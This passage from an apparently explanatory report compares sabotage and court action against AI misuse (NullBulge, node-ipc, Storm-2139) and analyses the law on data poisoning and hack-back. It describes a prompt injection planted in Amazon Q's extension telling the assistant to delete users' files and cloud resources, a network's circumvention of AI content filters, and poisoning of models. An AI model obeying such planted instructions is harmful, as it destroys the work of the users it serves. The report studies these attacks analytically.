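The criminal case supports that suspicion. *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, summarises the plea agreement of Ryan Kramer, a 25-year-old Californian. He admitted that in early 2024 he posted a program that purported to make AI art but gave him access to the computers of people who downloaded it. Prosecutors called NullBulge a fake Russia-based hacktivist group (hacktivists hack for a political cause).

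An employee of the Walt Disney Company downloaded the program to a personal computer in April or May 2024. Through that computer, Kramer gained access to an online account where the employee stored work and personal passwords. Kramer used them to enter Disney's workspace on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and copied about 1.1 terabytes of confidential data from thousands of channels.

In July, Kramer wrote to the employee as a member of NullBulge and threatened to publish Disney's data and the employee's personal information. The employee didn't reply. On 12 July, Kramer released the Disney files along with the employee's bank, medical and personal information. Kramer also admitted getting into the computers and accounts of at least two other people who had downloaded the program.

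Disney later switched from Slack to Microsoft Teams because of the leak, according to TechRadar's *Hacker pleads guilty to illegally accessing Disney Slack channels*. Kramer pleaded guilty to two felonies, breaking into a computer to get information and threatening to damage one. A federal judge sentenced him to 15 months, MyNewsLA reported. Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026) dates the sentencing to 15 May 2026, almost two years after the leak.

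#### Whether the motive was real

Some of NullBulge's choices fit its stated cause. It went after users of AI image tools, whom many artists resent, and used most of its website to explain the cause and its rules for choosing targets.

But much of NullBulge's other activity doesn't fit with opposing AI. SentinelOne found that it had sold stolen login data and stolen OpenAI API keys on a criminal forum. API keys are codes that let software use a paid service at the key owner's expense, so selling stolen ones helps other people use AI more cheaply. The players of a driving game had no obvious connection with AI art either. NullBulge's first Disney leak, in June 2024, included Photoshop files from the animated series *DuckTales*, so it published artists' work without their consent.

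SentinelOne concluded that NullBulge used an activist cause as cover for making money. That seems the best explanation, though the evidence for the sales comes from SentinelOne's investigation and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention them. Yona, in *Man Pleads Guilty To Disney Slack Hack Attack*, still described the motives as unclear after the plea deal. Kramer may have both disliked AI art and wanted money.

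Even with a sincere motive, the attack would have been no better as a countermeasure. The program couldn't distinguish someone copying a living illustrator's style from someone making birthday cards. There is no public evidence that the attack reduced the number of people using Stable Diffusion or made any artist's work harder to imitate.

### Sabotage of shared software

The closest precedent for sabotaging shared software in support of a political cause is the case of node-ipc, a small package, unrelated to AI, that helps programs exchange messages. In early 2022 it had about a million downloads a week, mostly because other software installed it automatically, so many people who had it on their computers had never heard of it.

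In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the package's maintainer released versions that guessed a computer's location from its internet address. If the computer seemed to be in Russia or Belarus, the code overwrote its files with a heart symbol. The maintainer removed the destructive code within about a day, and later versions left an anti-war message on the user's desktop instead. Because the code was public, the security company Snyk and others could establish what it did, but they could not tell how many people lost files.

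Unlike Kramer, the maintainer had a clear political motive and acted openly under an established account. But the sabotage was badly aimed, because a computer's location doesn't show what its owner thinks of the war, and an internet address is only a rough guide to location. The code could have destroyed the files of a Belarusian opposition group, or of someone elsewhere whose connection ran through Moscow.

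A maintainer who wanted to punish AI misuse would have even less information for choosing targets. The same image-processing package may run in an undressing app and in a hospital's scanning software, and it usually cannot detect which. Identifying only the misusers would require information about what people were doing with the program, and collecting it would mean spying on everyone else.

In July 2025, an outsider sabotaged an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, by getting a change into the extension's public code. Amazon shipped the change to users. It contained written instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. This was a form of prompt injection, aimed at an ordinary programmer's assistant instead of an attacker's agent.

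Amazon withdrew the release and said the planted instructions had not affected any customer. The intruder told reporters that the aim was to expose the company's poor security. If so, the sabotage was aimed at Amazon's carelessness rather than at anyone's misuse of AI, but Amazon's customers would have lost their work if it had succeeded.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to AI services using other people's API keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made images with them. Many of those images were sexual deepfakes of celebrities.

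Most details of the operation come from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which contains allegations, not court findings. It says the defendants took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. One program gave users a simple page for requesting images, and another passed their requests to Microsoft's service as if they came from the key's owner. The defendants also looked for ways around the filters that reject harmful requests. Microsoft says they made thousands of harmful images at the expense of the customers whose keys they stole.

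CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported that Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court on 19 December 2024. The judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court made the filings public on 10 January 2025.

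Seven weeks later, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but kept their names private to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of them, in Illinois, for a similar reason. The complaint says three of the unnamed users got into Microsoft's systems but did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules.

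#### The effect on the group

The seizure and the court papers alarmed the network. On channels Microsoft was monitoring, people speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Some also posted the lawyers' names, personal information and photographs, which exposed the lawyers to harassment.

Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact". The reaction shows that members knew about the case and that some feared the consequences, but people who fear a lawsuit may either stop or become more careful. Microsoft published no count of stolen keys, users or images before and after the seizure.

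The complaint itself suggests that an ordinary defensive measure had already stopped much of the misuse:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Microsoft discovers that someone is using customers' keys to make prohibited images |
| September 2024 | The misuse of those keys ends after Microsoft cancels and replaces them |
| 19 December 2024 | Microsoft files its lawsuit |
| 10 January 2025 | The court's authorisation to seize the website becomes public |
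| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft names four defendants |

Microsoft says the defendants would have kept using the stolen keys after September 2024 if it had not replaced them. The lawsuit came three months later, so it can't have caused the drop in use. It may have helped prevent the group from resuming, which the complaint warns it would probably do once it obtained more keys. Taking away the website should have made that harder, at least for users who relied on it to get the software.

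Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations up to June 2026, says the action cut off the group's revenue and limited its ability to misuse AI, but gives no figures for either. Other criminals still steal such credentials. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attackers collecting them from exposed AI systems, though these attackers may have no connection with Storm-2139.

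#### When replacing keys isn't enough

Ordinary defence worked less well in another Microsoft case than it had with the stolen keys. The defendants sold fraudulently obtained digital certificates, which help malicious programs pass as trustworthy ones. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the defendants carried on. A New York federal court ruled on the case in May 2026 and, according to the legal blog internetcases, treated the failure of the revocations as a reason to allow the seizure of a domain.

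This seems a sensible test for offensive action in general, because a defender who has already tried the milder remedy can show whether it failed. NullBulge's victims received no such warning or milder treatment, and the node-ipc maintainer could have published the anti-war message without destroying anyone's files.

### How the sabotage and the court action compare

The table covers four cases. The last column concerns the wrong that the person or company said they were opposing.

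| Case | Choice of target | Reversibility | Accountability | Known lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NullBulge | Users of AI tools, players of a game, and Disney | Victims can change passwords but can't recall published medical records | Kramer received a prison sentence almost two years after the leak | None on AI imitation of artists |
| node-ipc | Any computer that seemed to be in Russia or Belarus | Owners needed backups | The maintainer faced public criticism, but no prosecution appears to have followed | None on the war |
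| Amazon Q | Users of a coding assistant | Amazon reported no losses to reverse | The intruder stayed anonymous | Publicity about the security flaw |
| Storm-2139 | One website and identified defendants | A court can return a domain | Microsoft had to justify the seizure to a judge | Unmeasured |

#### Choice of target

The saboteurs in the three cases chose victims by the software they used or their apparent location. Microsoft, by contrast, had to describe the people and the website it was pursuing and explain their part in the scheme. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* explains that Microsoft's malware cases start from detailed information about the specific domains and internet addresses that criminals use to control the malware.

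A takedown can harm lawful users even when a judge has approved it. In 2014, Microsoft persuaded a Nevada court to give it authority over nearly two dozen domains belonging to No-IP, a company that helps people reach computers whose internet addresses change. Criminals were using the service to control malicious software that Microsoft blamed for more than 7.4 million infections, but many lawful customers used it too. The seizure shut down millions of websites, Krebs on Security (2014) reported. That is far more collateral harm than anyone has documented in the sabotage cases.

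The Storm-2139 seizure was much narrower, and no comparable outage appears to have followed. The No-IP case suggests that disruption to other users depends more on how many people share the seized system than on whether a court approved the seizure. A court that hears only from the company asking for the seizure may not learn who else depends on the system.

#### Reversibility and accountability

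Court action has a clearer advantage after something goes wrong, because the damage is easier to reverse. Microsoft returned No-IP's domains within days, and most of the websites could come back online. Kramer couldn't undo the publication of the employee's medical information, and the node-ipc maintainer couldn't restore an overwritten file by withdrawing the code.

Courts can also protect evidence. In the 2026 certificate case, the judge ordered the preservation of the defendants' hosted virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a provider's hardware. A saboteur who wiped those machines would have temporarily stopped the operation but might have destroyed records of who ran it and who its victims were.

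No-IP also knew whom to blame and which court to go to. People who lost files to node-ipc could complain to its maintainer, but those who downloaded Kramer's program had to wait for the FBI to find out who had attacked them. Kramer was eventually punished for harming them, but they had no chance to object before the harm happened.

The defendants in the Storm-2139 case can in principle contest Microsoft's claims, but someone in Iran or Vietnam may find it hard to defend a civil case in Virginia. Microsoft is therefore accountable mostly to the judge, which is still more accountability than any of the saboteurs accepted.

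#### Lasting effect

None of the three acts of sabotage is known to have reduced the conduct its author objected to. There is somewhat better evidence that court-ordered disruption works, though not from the Storm-2139 case. In its list of operations, Microsoft says that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it seized the infrastructure of Storm-1152, a Vietnamese operation that had created some 750 million fake Microsoft accounts. That figure is Microsoft's own measurement, and the seizure may account for only part of the drop because the company improved its detection at the same time.

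Some of Microsoft's cases led to arrests or prison sentences. In November 2024, Microsoft seized 240 domains from a service that sold password-stealing kits, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. Police in Nigeria made arrests three months after a similar seizure in September 2025. Microsoft said it was also preparing criminal referrals for Storm-2139, but its list includes no arrests in that case.

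Operators also tend to rebuild after a seizure. In some cases, Microsoft has arrangements that let it take over new domains without starting a new case. In a case against Chinese spies that began in December 2021, a court-appointed monitor oversaw this work until June 2025. A saboteur could also attack repeatedly, but each attack would risk hitting the wrong people, and nobody would check the choice of target.

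### Successes that stay secret

Public cases probably make private sabotage look worse than it is. Kramer's attack became famous because it harmed a large company and an innocent employee. Someone who wiped a deepfake service's server would have good reason to keep quiet, and the service's owner would be unlikely to call the police. An attack that worked and hurt no one else might therefore leave no public record.

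The reports could also be biased in the opposite direction, by leaving out failures. An attacker who damages the wrong server may never find out, and its owner may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault or crime. Companies have reasons to publicise successful takedowns and say little about groups that reappeared under another name.

Four cases therefore can't show how common sabotage is or what share of attempts succeed. Counting the cases that reach the news wouldn't help much, because more interest from reporters would raise the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

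Researchers could learn more by measuring the misuse itself. Cui and colleagues counted thousands of sexual deepfakes on one forum and estimated which models had made them. Researchers could repeat such a count before and after a known takedown, and on other forums at the same times, to see whether the supply fell and whether users moved to another tool. Microsoft could do something similar for Storm-2139 by using its own records to compare how many prohibited images people made with stolen keys in the months before September 2024, from then until the seizure, and after the seizure.

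## What existing law says about poisons, traps and break-ins

Ryan Kramer received a prison sentence after hiding malicious code in an AI tool, but no court appears to have decided whether it is a crime to poison a web page or release a self-destructing model. The answer depends largely on whether making a model worse counts as damaging a computer, and on whether a company that copies a file without asking has accepted whatever the file contains.

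### The elements of the US offence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) has separate offences for breaking into a computer and for damaging one. Most poisons and traps involve no break-in, so the damage offence matters more. It applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer.

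A prosecutor has to prove four main elements:

- Transmission: the person knowingly sent the material or caused someone else to send it.
- Damage: the result was "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of a system, a program, data or information.
- Intent: the person meant to cause the damage. Recklessness is enough only for a lesser offence, which also requires unauthorised access.
- Lack of authorisation: nobody entitled to permit the damage had done so.

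Nearly any machine connected to the internet counts as a "protected computer", so whether a computer qualifies rarely decides a case. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if the harm is serious enough, such as costing victims at least $5,000 within a year or affecting ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year. The Act also punishes attempts, so someone could face charges over poisoned data even if a filter removed it.

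Courts have read some of these terms broadly. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which jamming a police radio system counted as transmission. In another, Time Warner Cable slowed its customers' file sharing by sending signals to their computers, and the court held that the signals didn't have to be malicious to violate the Act.

Researchers who test poisoning have some protection. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes a Justice Department policy under which federal prosecutors should decline to bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and an activist who hopes to ruin a model would have trouble qualifying as a good-faith researcher.

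### Posting a perturbed image

An artist who posts a picture treated with Glaze or Nightshade knows that other people's computers will download it. Lawyers could still argue about who caused its transmission to an AI company, because the company's crawler requested the file.

Damage is harder to establish. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) says that poisoning could plausibly violate the Act, with the poisoned examples serving as the "code", but raises the question of exactly when a model becomes damaged. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) goes further and calls poisoning a prima facie violation, meaning that the facts would establish the offence unless the defendant could rebut them.

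Their example was a running service that kept learning from its users, like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to make racist remarks within a day. But an artist's picture usually ends up in the training data for a model that doesn't exist yet. The company training the model could argue that the picture made its system less reliable than it would otherwise have been. The artist could reply that nobody can impair the integrity of a model that hasn't been built. No court has decided between these arguments.

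The two papers also differ on whether the Act covers misleading a finished model. The earlier one suggested that it might cover fooling a bank's cheque-reading system, because the bank would lose money. The later one concluded that a wrong answer impairs neither the system nor its data. That reading seems closer to the statute, since the system works as well on the next cheque as it did before. It would also protect people who use PhotoGuard, which leaves the editing model unchanged.

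Intent would be easier to prove against users of Nightshade than against users of Glaze, because only Nightshade is meant to spoil the whole model. The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023) described the tool as a way to "poison" images, so artists who choose it can hardly deny wanting to cause damage, though they can say they wanted to damage only models whose makers took the picture without permission. A serious charge against one artist still seems unlikely, because a prosecutor would have to trace the harm to a few pictures among billions.

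### Serving false pages to a crawler

A site owner who sends generated pages to a crawler has clearly transmitted information. An owner who passes the crawler's requests to Poison Fountain has probably caused a transmission too.

The crawler's disregard for an opt-out does not help the owner much. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, dismissed a copyright claim that OpenAI had bypassed the robots.txt files of the publisher Ziff Davis. He compared the files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025). Three days later, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to let Ziff Davis try again with more detailed allegations, because a robots.txt file has no effect on a crawler unless the crawler's maker chooses to obey it. These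 rulings were about copyright, not hacking, but even if the crawler had broken the law, the anti-hacking statute has no exception for damaging a wrongdoer's computer.

Consent is a better defence, because the crawler requested the page. The company running the crawler would answer that requesting a page doesn't give permission to damage the system that receives the page. Courts have not settled the question.

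A tarpit seems the safer of the two kinds of false page. Calo and colleagues cite cases in which floods of emails or phone calls counted as damage because they reduced the victim's ability to use a system. But those victims had not asked for the messages and couldn't easily stop them, whereas an operator can end the crawler's visit at any time.

Pages designed to corrupt a model raise the same doubts about damage as Nightshade does. Poison Fountain's makers would find it hard to contest intent, because their published wish to "inflict damage" nearly repeats the statute's wording. Proving actual damage would be much harder if investigators could find only a few of the service's documents, as with the public archive.

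Fraud law could also apply. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers may feed false information to AI systems to test them. But the federal wire fraud statute concerns schemes to obtain money or property. It seems not to cover a site owner who gains nothing from the false pages, but it may cover a company that plants a fake medical study to sell a product.

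### Releasing weights that fail under harmful fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant weights raise few problems under the Act, because a product that is hard to modify doesn't damage anything. Self-destructing weights raise more. If a bank fine-tunes such a model on scam messages for staff training and the model collapses, the bank has lost a working program, and the developer intended that kind of fine-tuning to cause the collapse.

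The developer has two good answers. The bank's own training changed the weights, and a clear warning with the download would suggest that the bank had accepted the risk. Without a warning, the closest precedents involve software vendors who hid disabling code in their products. In North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg (1996), a federal court in California let a customer proceed with a claim about such code in an update. But that customer was already relying on the software, whereas a self-destructing model fails only if someone trains it in a particular way, and no court appears to have considered such a model.

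The Act rules out lawsuits over the negligent design of software. This would protect a developer whose model broke by accident, but not one who intended it to break.

### Destructive code and break-ins

The law is much more settled about destructive code in a shared tool. Someone who uploads code that wipes users' files has transmitted a program and intended damage. Agreeing to install the tool does not count as consent to losing files, and it makes no difference if some of the users were making deepfakes. The 2020 paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues describes tampering with models or code on the way to users as probably violating the damage offence.

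Breaking into a misuser's server falls under the access offence, even if the intruder damages nothing. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed that offence, holding that people who may use a computer don't violate the Act merely by using it for an improper purpose. The ruling could help a customer who breaks a chatbot's terms of service, but Raghavan and colleagues point out that it is unlikely to help a company that enters an attacker's system without permission.

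The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A presidential memorandum of August 2026 would let vetted companies carry out such operations under federal supervision, but Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* says it is unclear how far the exemption protects them.

### Lawsuits by people who were harmed

Someone harmed by a countermeasure can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, normally within two years, if the damage meets one of the Act's thresholds, such as $5,000 in losses. Money spent investigating and repairing a system counts as loss, so a company that found poison in its data could reach $5,000 quickly.

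Negligence, the ordinary legal claim for harm caused by carelessness, requires no intent. A programmer who installed faulty code from a chatbot would have to show that the poisoner owed a duty to take care, failed to take it and thereby caused the loss. Causation would usually be the hardest to prove, because chatbots also make mistakes without being poisoned. AI products also combine open-source and commercial parts, so an injured person may be unable to establish which part failed, according to the 2018 paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues.

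US courts also tend to reject negligence claims by strangers whose only loss is financial, so a university that had to retrain a model would have a weak claim. A patient injured by a poisoned medical tool would have a better one if the evidence could show that the poisoning caused the injury. A hospital would have the easiest case to prove if a defender took over its hijacked computer, since records might show who entered the machine and what they did.

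#### The spring-gun case

Katko v. Briney, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in 1971, is the best-known American case about traps for wrongdoers. The Brineys owned an empty farmhouse that people kept breaking into. They put up "no trespassing" signs, and later rigged a shotgun in a bedroom to fire when the door opened. It badly wounded Marvin Katko in the leg when he came to take old bottles and jars. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the court upheld the award, holding that owners may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect an unoccupied building.

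The case shows that a wrongdoer can sue over a trap and that owners can't use a device to do what they couldn't lawfully do in person. A spring gun shoots whoever triggers it, whether a thief or a firefighter, and code that wipes every computer in a region is similarly indiscriminate.

But the court's reasoning rested on the value of human life compared with property. A crawler can't be physically injured, so the rule in Katko provides little reason to forbid tarpits or altered pictures. It is more relevant to a strike that might disable a hospital's computer, because patients could be injured.

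The comparison also understates one danger, because a poisoned document can affect people who have never visited the site it came from, whereas the shotgun could hurt only people who came to the farmhouse.

### Whether removing a perturbation is unlawful

If the law recognised a perturbation as a digital lock, artists could sue people for removing it. Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects two kinds of technical measure. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, distinguishes access controls, which restrict who can get at a work, from copy controls, which restrict what people can do with it. Bypassing an access control is unlawful. For copy controls, the law bans trafficking in tools designed mainly to defeat them, but not the act of defeating one.

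A measure controls access if it normally requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" with the owner's authority. The film industry's encryption of DVDs meets this test because a disc plays only on licensed equipment. A picture treated with Glaze doesn't seem to meet it, because anyone, including a crawler, can open the file in the usual way. The perturbation only affects what a model later learns from the picture.

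Artists could cite a recent case in reply. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that a court allowed Reddit to sue over the bypassing of SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated programs out of its search results. The defendants argued that SearchGuard couldn't be an access control because people could read the same results freely. The court disagreed, comparing it to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for visitors. Perturbations also affect machines differently from people, but a program still receives every pixel of a perturbed picture, whereas SearchGuard keeps it from getting the text at all.

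Perturbations make somewhat better copy controls. To qualify, they would have to limit something that only the copyright owner may do, such as copying or adapting the work. Glaze doesn't prevent copying, and copyright doesn't cover the artistic style it protects. PhotoGuard is more likely to qualify because it interferes with editing, and an edited photograph may be an adaptation. Even then, most deepfake victims would benefit little, because the photographer usually owns the copyright and removing the protection would not violate this section. Distributing a purpose-built removal tool might violate it, but making an ordinary image generator probably would not.

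Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) say in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* that courts disagree about whether bypassing even a recognised access control supports a lawsuit on its own. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allows such claims, and the Federal Circuit does not. In August 2026, Judge Saylor let record companies pursue a claim that the music generator Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading, but left open whether that protection controls access or only copying.

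Developers might try the same law against people who strip the safeguards from a model. Henderson and Lemley (2024) consider such claims in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* and note that copyright doesn't currently protect the output of generative AI. The claims are also harder to make for downloadable weights, because the user already has the whole file. Saylor discusses a case in which a court found no access control on printer software because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory.

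European copyright law may be more favourable to artists. The EU's 2001 copyright directive forbids bypassing technology designed to restrict acts that the owner hasn't authorised, whether that technology controls access or copying, and it mentions transforming a work as one method of protection. A perturbation therefore has a better chance of qualifying for protection in the EU, though no European court appears to have decided the question.

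### Britain, the European Union and the Budapest Convention

A page posted in Leeds can feed false data to a crawler run from Virginia, so more than one country's law may apply. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to criminalise certain computer offences, and the United States, the United Kingdom and most EU countries have joined. EU Directive 2013/40 sets similar minimum rules for nearly all member states, while Britain relies on its Computer Misuse Act of 1990.

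| Law | Harm covered by its main damage offences | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, (a)(5)(A) | Impairing the integrity or availability of systems, programs, data or information | Intent to damage |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Impairing a computer or program, hindering access, or making data less reliable | Knowing that the act is unauthorised, and either intending the harm or being reckless about it |
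| EU Directive 2013/40, articles 4 and 5 | Seriously hindering a system, or damaging, deleting or altering its data | Intent |
| Budapest Convention, articles 4 and 5 | Much the same as the directive | Intent |

The British offence is the easiest to extend to poisoning. It refers to the reliability of data and covers temporary harm. It also doesn't require the offender to have a particular computer in mind, so it would be no defence that the poisoner wasn't targeting a specific crawler.

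The two sides would still dispute whether the act was unauthorised. In DPP v Lennon, a 2006 case, a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court accepted that anyone with an email address normally consents to receiving emails, but said that this didn't extend to emails sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that a crawler's operator likewise consents to receiving pages, but not pages sent to disrupt its system. The defence would reply that the crawler, unlike the employer, had requested what it received.

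The directive and the convention fit poisoned pages less well. A false page adds to a company's collection without deleting or altering what is already there. A model that gives some wrong answers still works, so prosecutors would also struggle to prove serious hindrance. EU countries can go further than the directive, and some may have broader offences.

Destructive code and break-ins are much easier to prosecute under all these laws. The directive and the convention apply only to acts done "without right", and according to the convention's explanatory report, defences such as self-defence or necessity may make an act lawful. National courts decide how far those defences go. A company that could have blocked an attacker would struggle to show that it needed to break into the attacker's server.

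### Duties to resist poisoning

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to defend their systems against poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and medicine, to withstand outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, their developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with the ready-made models they use as components. Separate rules require adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models.

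These duties fall on the developer. The Act creates no offence for the person who planted the poison, but national criminal law still applies. Gadget Review's *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* says the Act offers little protection to individuals who resist AI in this way.

A developer who ignored obvious poison could be in breach even if the poisoner had committed a crime. This could also indirectly affect the makers of booby-trapped weights, because a company that builds a medical product on downloaded weights has to guard against hidden faults in them, including faults that someone put there to stop misuse.

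### Poisoning as self-help

In law, "self-help" means remedying a wrong without going to court. For example, a homeowner may cut back a neighbour's overhanging branches but may not enter the neighbour's garden and cut down the tree. Supporters of data poisoning see it as similar to cutting the branches, because artists and site owners change only their own pictures and pages.

The case for self-help is strongest where the official remedy comes too late. In *Self-Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, Yacura (2024) points out that OpenAI's opt-out form covers only future datasets, so a picture already in a dataset presumably stays there. She thinks Glaze and Nightshade may give artists some peace of mind until stricter rules take effect. Lawsuits are also expensive, and an artist may never learn which companies copied a picture.

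Bick (2024), writing in a legal newsletter, goes further and calls poisoning AI a "novel legal self-help technique". But Bick describes the technique as modifying an AI algorithm so that it produces particular errors, to secure AI data and programs. Companies can usually do that to their own systems, but that doesn't mean artists may do it to someone else's.

The Conversation (2026) presents poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience, in the tradition of boycotts and sabotage. This is a moral defence more than a legal one, because people who practise civil disobedience usually accept that they may be breaking the law. The article also warns that poisoning could hurt users who rely too heavily on AI.

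Critics object that protection can go too far. NLIU CSIPR's *Poisoning to Protect*, an Indian law-school article about Nightshade, argues that copyright gives creators limited control in exchange for the public's eventual access to their work. It also warns that widespread poisoning could hold back useful systems, such as AI for medical imaging. The medical example is weak, since few hospitals train imaging software on art from the web, but the point about copyright's limits is serious.

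Self-help is also justified only as a response to a legal wrong. If US courts decide that a company's training was fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent, the company did not legally wrong the artist by training on the picture. The artist could still alter the picture, because nobody has a general duty to supply good training data, but could no longer justify deliberately damaging the company's model as a response to infringement.

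In the EU, copyright owners can opt out of most commercial text and data mining, so ignoring a valid opt-out may infringe copyright. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* reports that national courts have disagreed about what makes an opt-out valid. Clearer rules would give site owners a stronger claim in court and weaken the argument that poisoning data is their only remedy.

Artists who have never agreed to an AI company's terms of service don't seem to violate them just by using Glaze before posting their work, although Gadget Review suggests that artists probably do. But artists who upload pictures to a social network have accepted that network's rules, which may forbid deliberately harmful files.

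## Official and proposed hack-back programmes

American politicians have tried since 2017 to legalise some private hacking. In August 2026 the White House ordered a programme in which vetted companies would hack foreign criminal groups with the federal government's approval. The programme could target a foreign gang that blackmails Americans with deepfakes, but not most people who misuse AI.

### From a legal defence to letters of marque

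The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have protected people from prosecution for hacking back if an attacker kept entering their computers. They could have entered the attacker's computer without permission to identify the attacker, watch the attacker's methods or interrupt the attack. The bill would not have protected them if they destroyed other people's data or deliberately gained remote access to an intermediary's computer, such as a hospital machine that the attacker had hijacked. They would have had to notify the FBI and wait for it to acknowledge the notice, but would not have needed its approval.

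The sponsors argued that criminals had little to fear from the law, since the Justice Department had prosecuted only 153 computer fraud cases in 2015. Their bill would also have let defenders' canary tokens, or digital tripwires, keep reporting from an intruder's machine. But it would have expired after two years, and it left defenders open to civil suits from any Americans they targeted. Neither this bill nor a 2019 version got a floor vote, according to The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address*. The original bill would not have helped a woman whose profile picture someone had turned into a sexual deepfake, because nobody had broken into her computer.

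Later proposals would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships attack a government's enemies. Representative David Schweikert introduced one in August 2025. His office's announcement, *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), described it as a way to deputise licensed cyber operators. The bill itself, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, goes much further than that, letting the president commission "privately armed and equipped persons" to seize cybercriminals and their property abroad. It also counts foreign governments as possible criminal enterprises. Its list of cybercrimes includes trafficking in passwords and other means of unauthorised access, which would cover many sellers of stolen access to AI services. Congress had not acted on the bill by March 2026, when Bloomberg Government published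 *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*.

That month the administration published a five-page national strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). It promised to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives for companies to disrupt adversaries' networks, but gave them no new legal powers. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) noted that the strategy did not endorse companies acting on their own.

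Senator Mike Lee's bill of July 2026 is more clearly about hacking than Schweikert's. According to *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), a statement from his office, the president could license private hackers to act against foreigners responsible for cyberattacks on Americans. Licence holders would post a bond, log everything they did and avoid knowingly targeting US citizens. Nobody could sue them for anything the licence authorised. Up to 15% of the assets they recovered could go into a bounty fund.

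Bounties of that kind would draw hackers towards criminals with money, such as a ransomware gang with a full cryptocurrency wallet. A forum whose members swap sexual deepfakes for free would have nothing to seize. The ban on lawsuits also couldn't bind a foreign court.

### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

Without waiting for Congress, President Trump issued *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that orders the National Coordination Center, a federal body, to set up a programme for hacking foreign criminal groups.

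Only private US companies can take part, and each needs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Officials must set minimum standards for a company's technical skill, its record in cyber operations, the security of its premises and the vetting of its staff. They must also reassess each company at least once a year. The standards must accommodate small specialist firms as well as large ones.

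Participating companies may also make commercial agreements with other businesses. A bank or an AI company could pass on threat information from its normal work, which the participant could use to propose an operation. Participants must disclose these agreements to the Center. The government decides which operations go ahead, but a victim that can afford such an agreement is more likely to get an operation proposed.

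The memorandum allows two kinds of operation:

- A cyber surveillance operation secretly collects information from computers without their owner's permission. It can include temporary disruption, as long as nobody intends this to cause physical effects or make the system less usable.
- A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts or destroys computer systems, the data on them or equipment that they control.

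For example, copying a deepfake gang's customer records would be surveillance, and wiping its server would be an effects operation. The same company could do both, because the memorandum allows surveillance that gathers information for later attacks.

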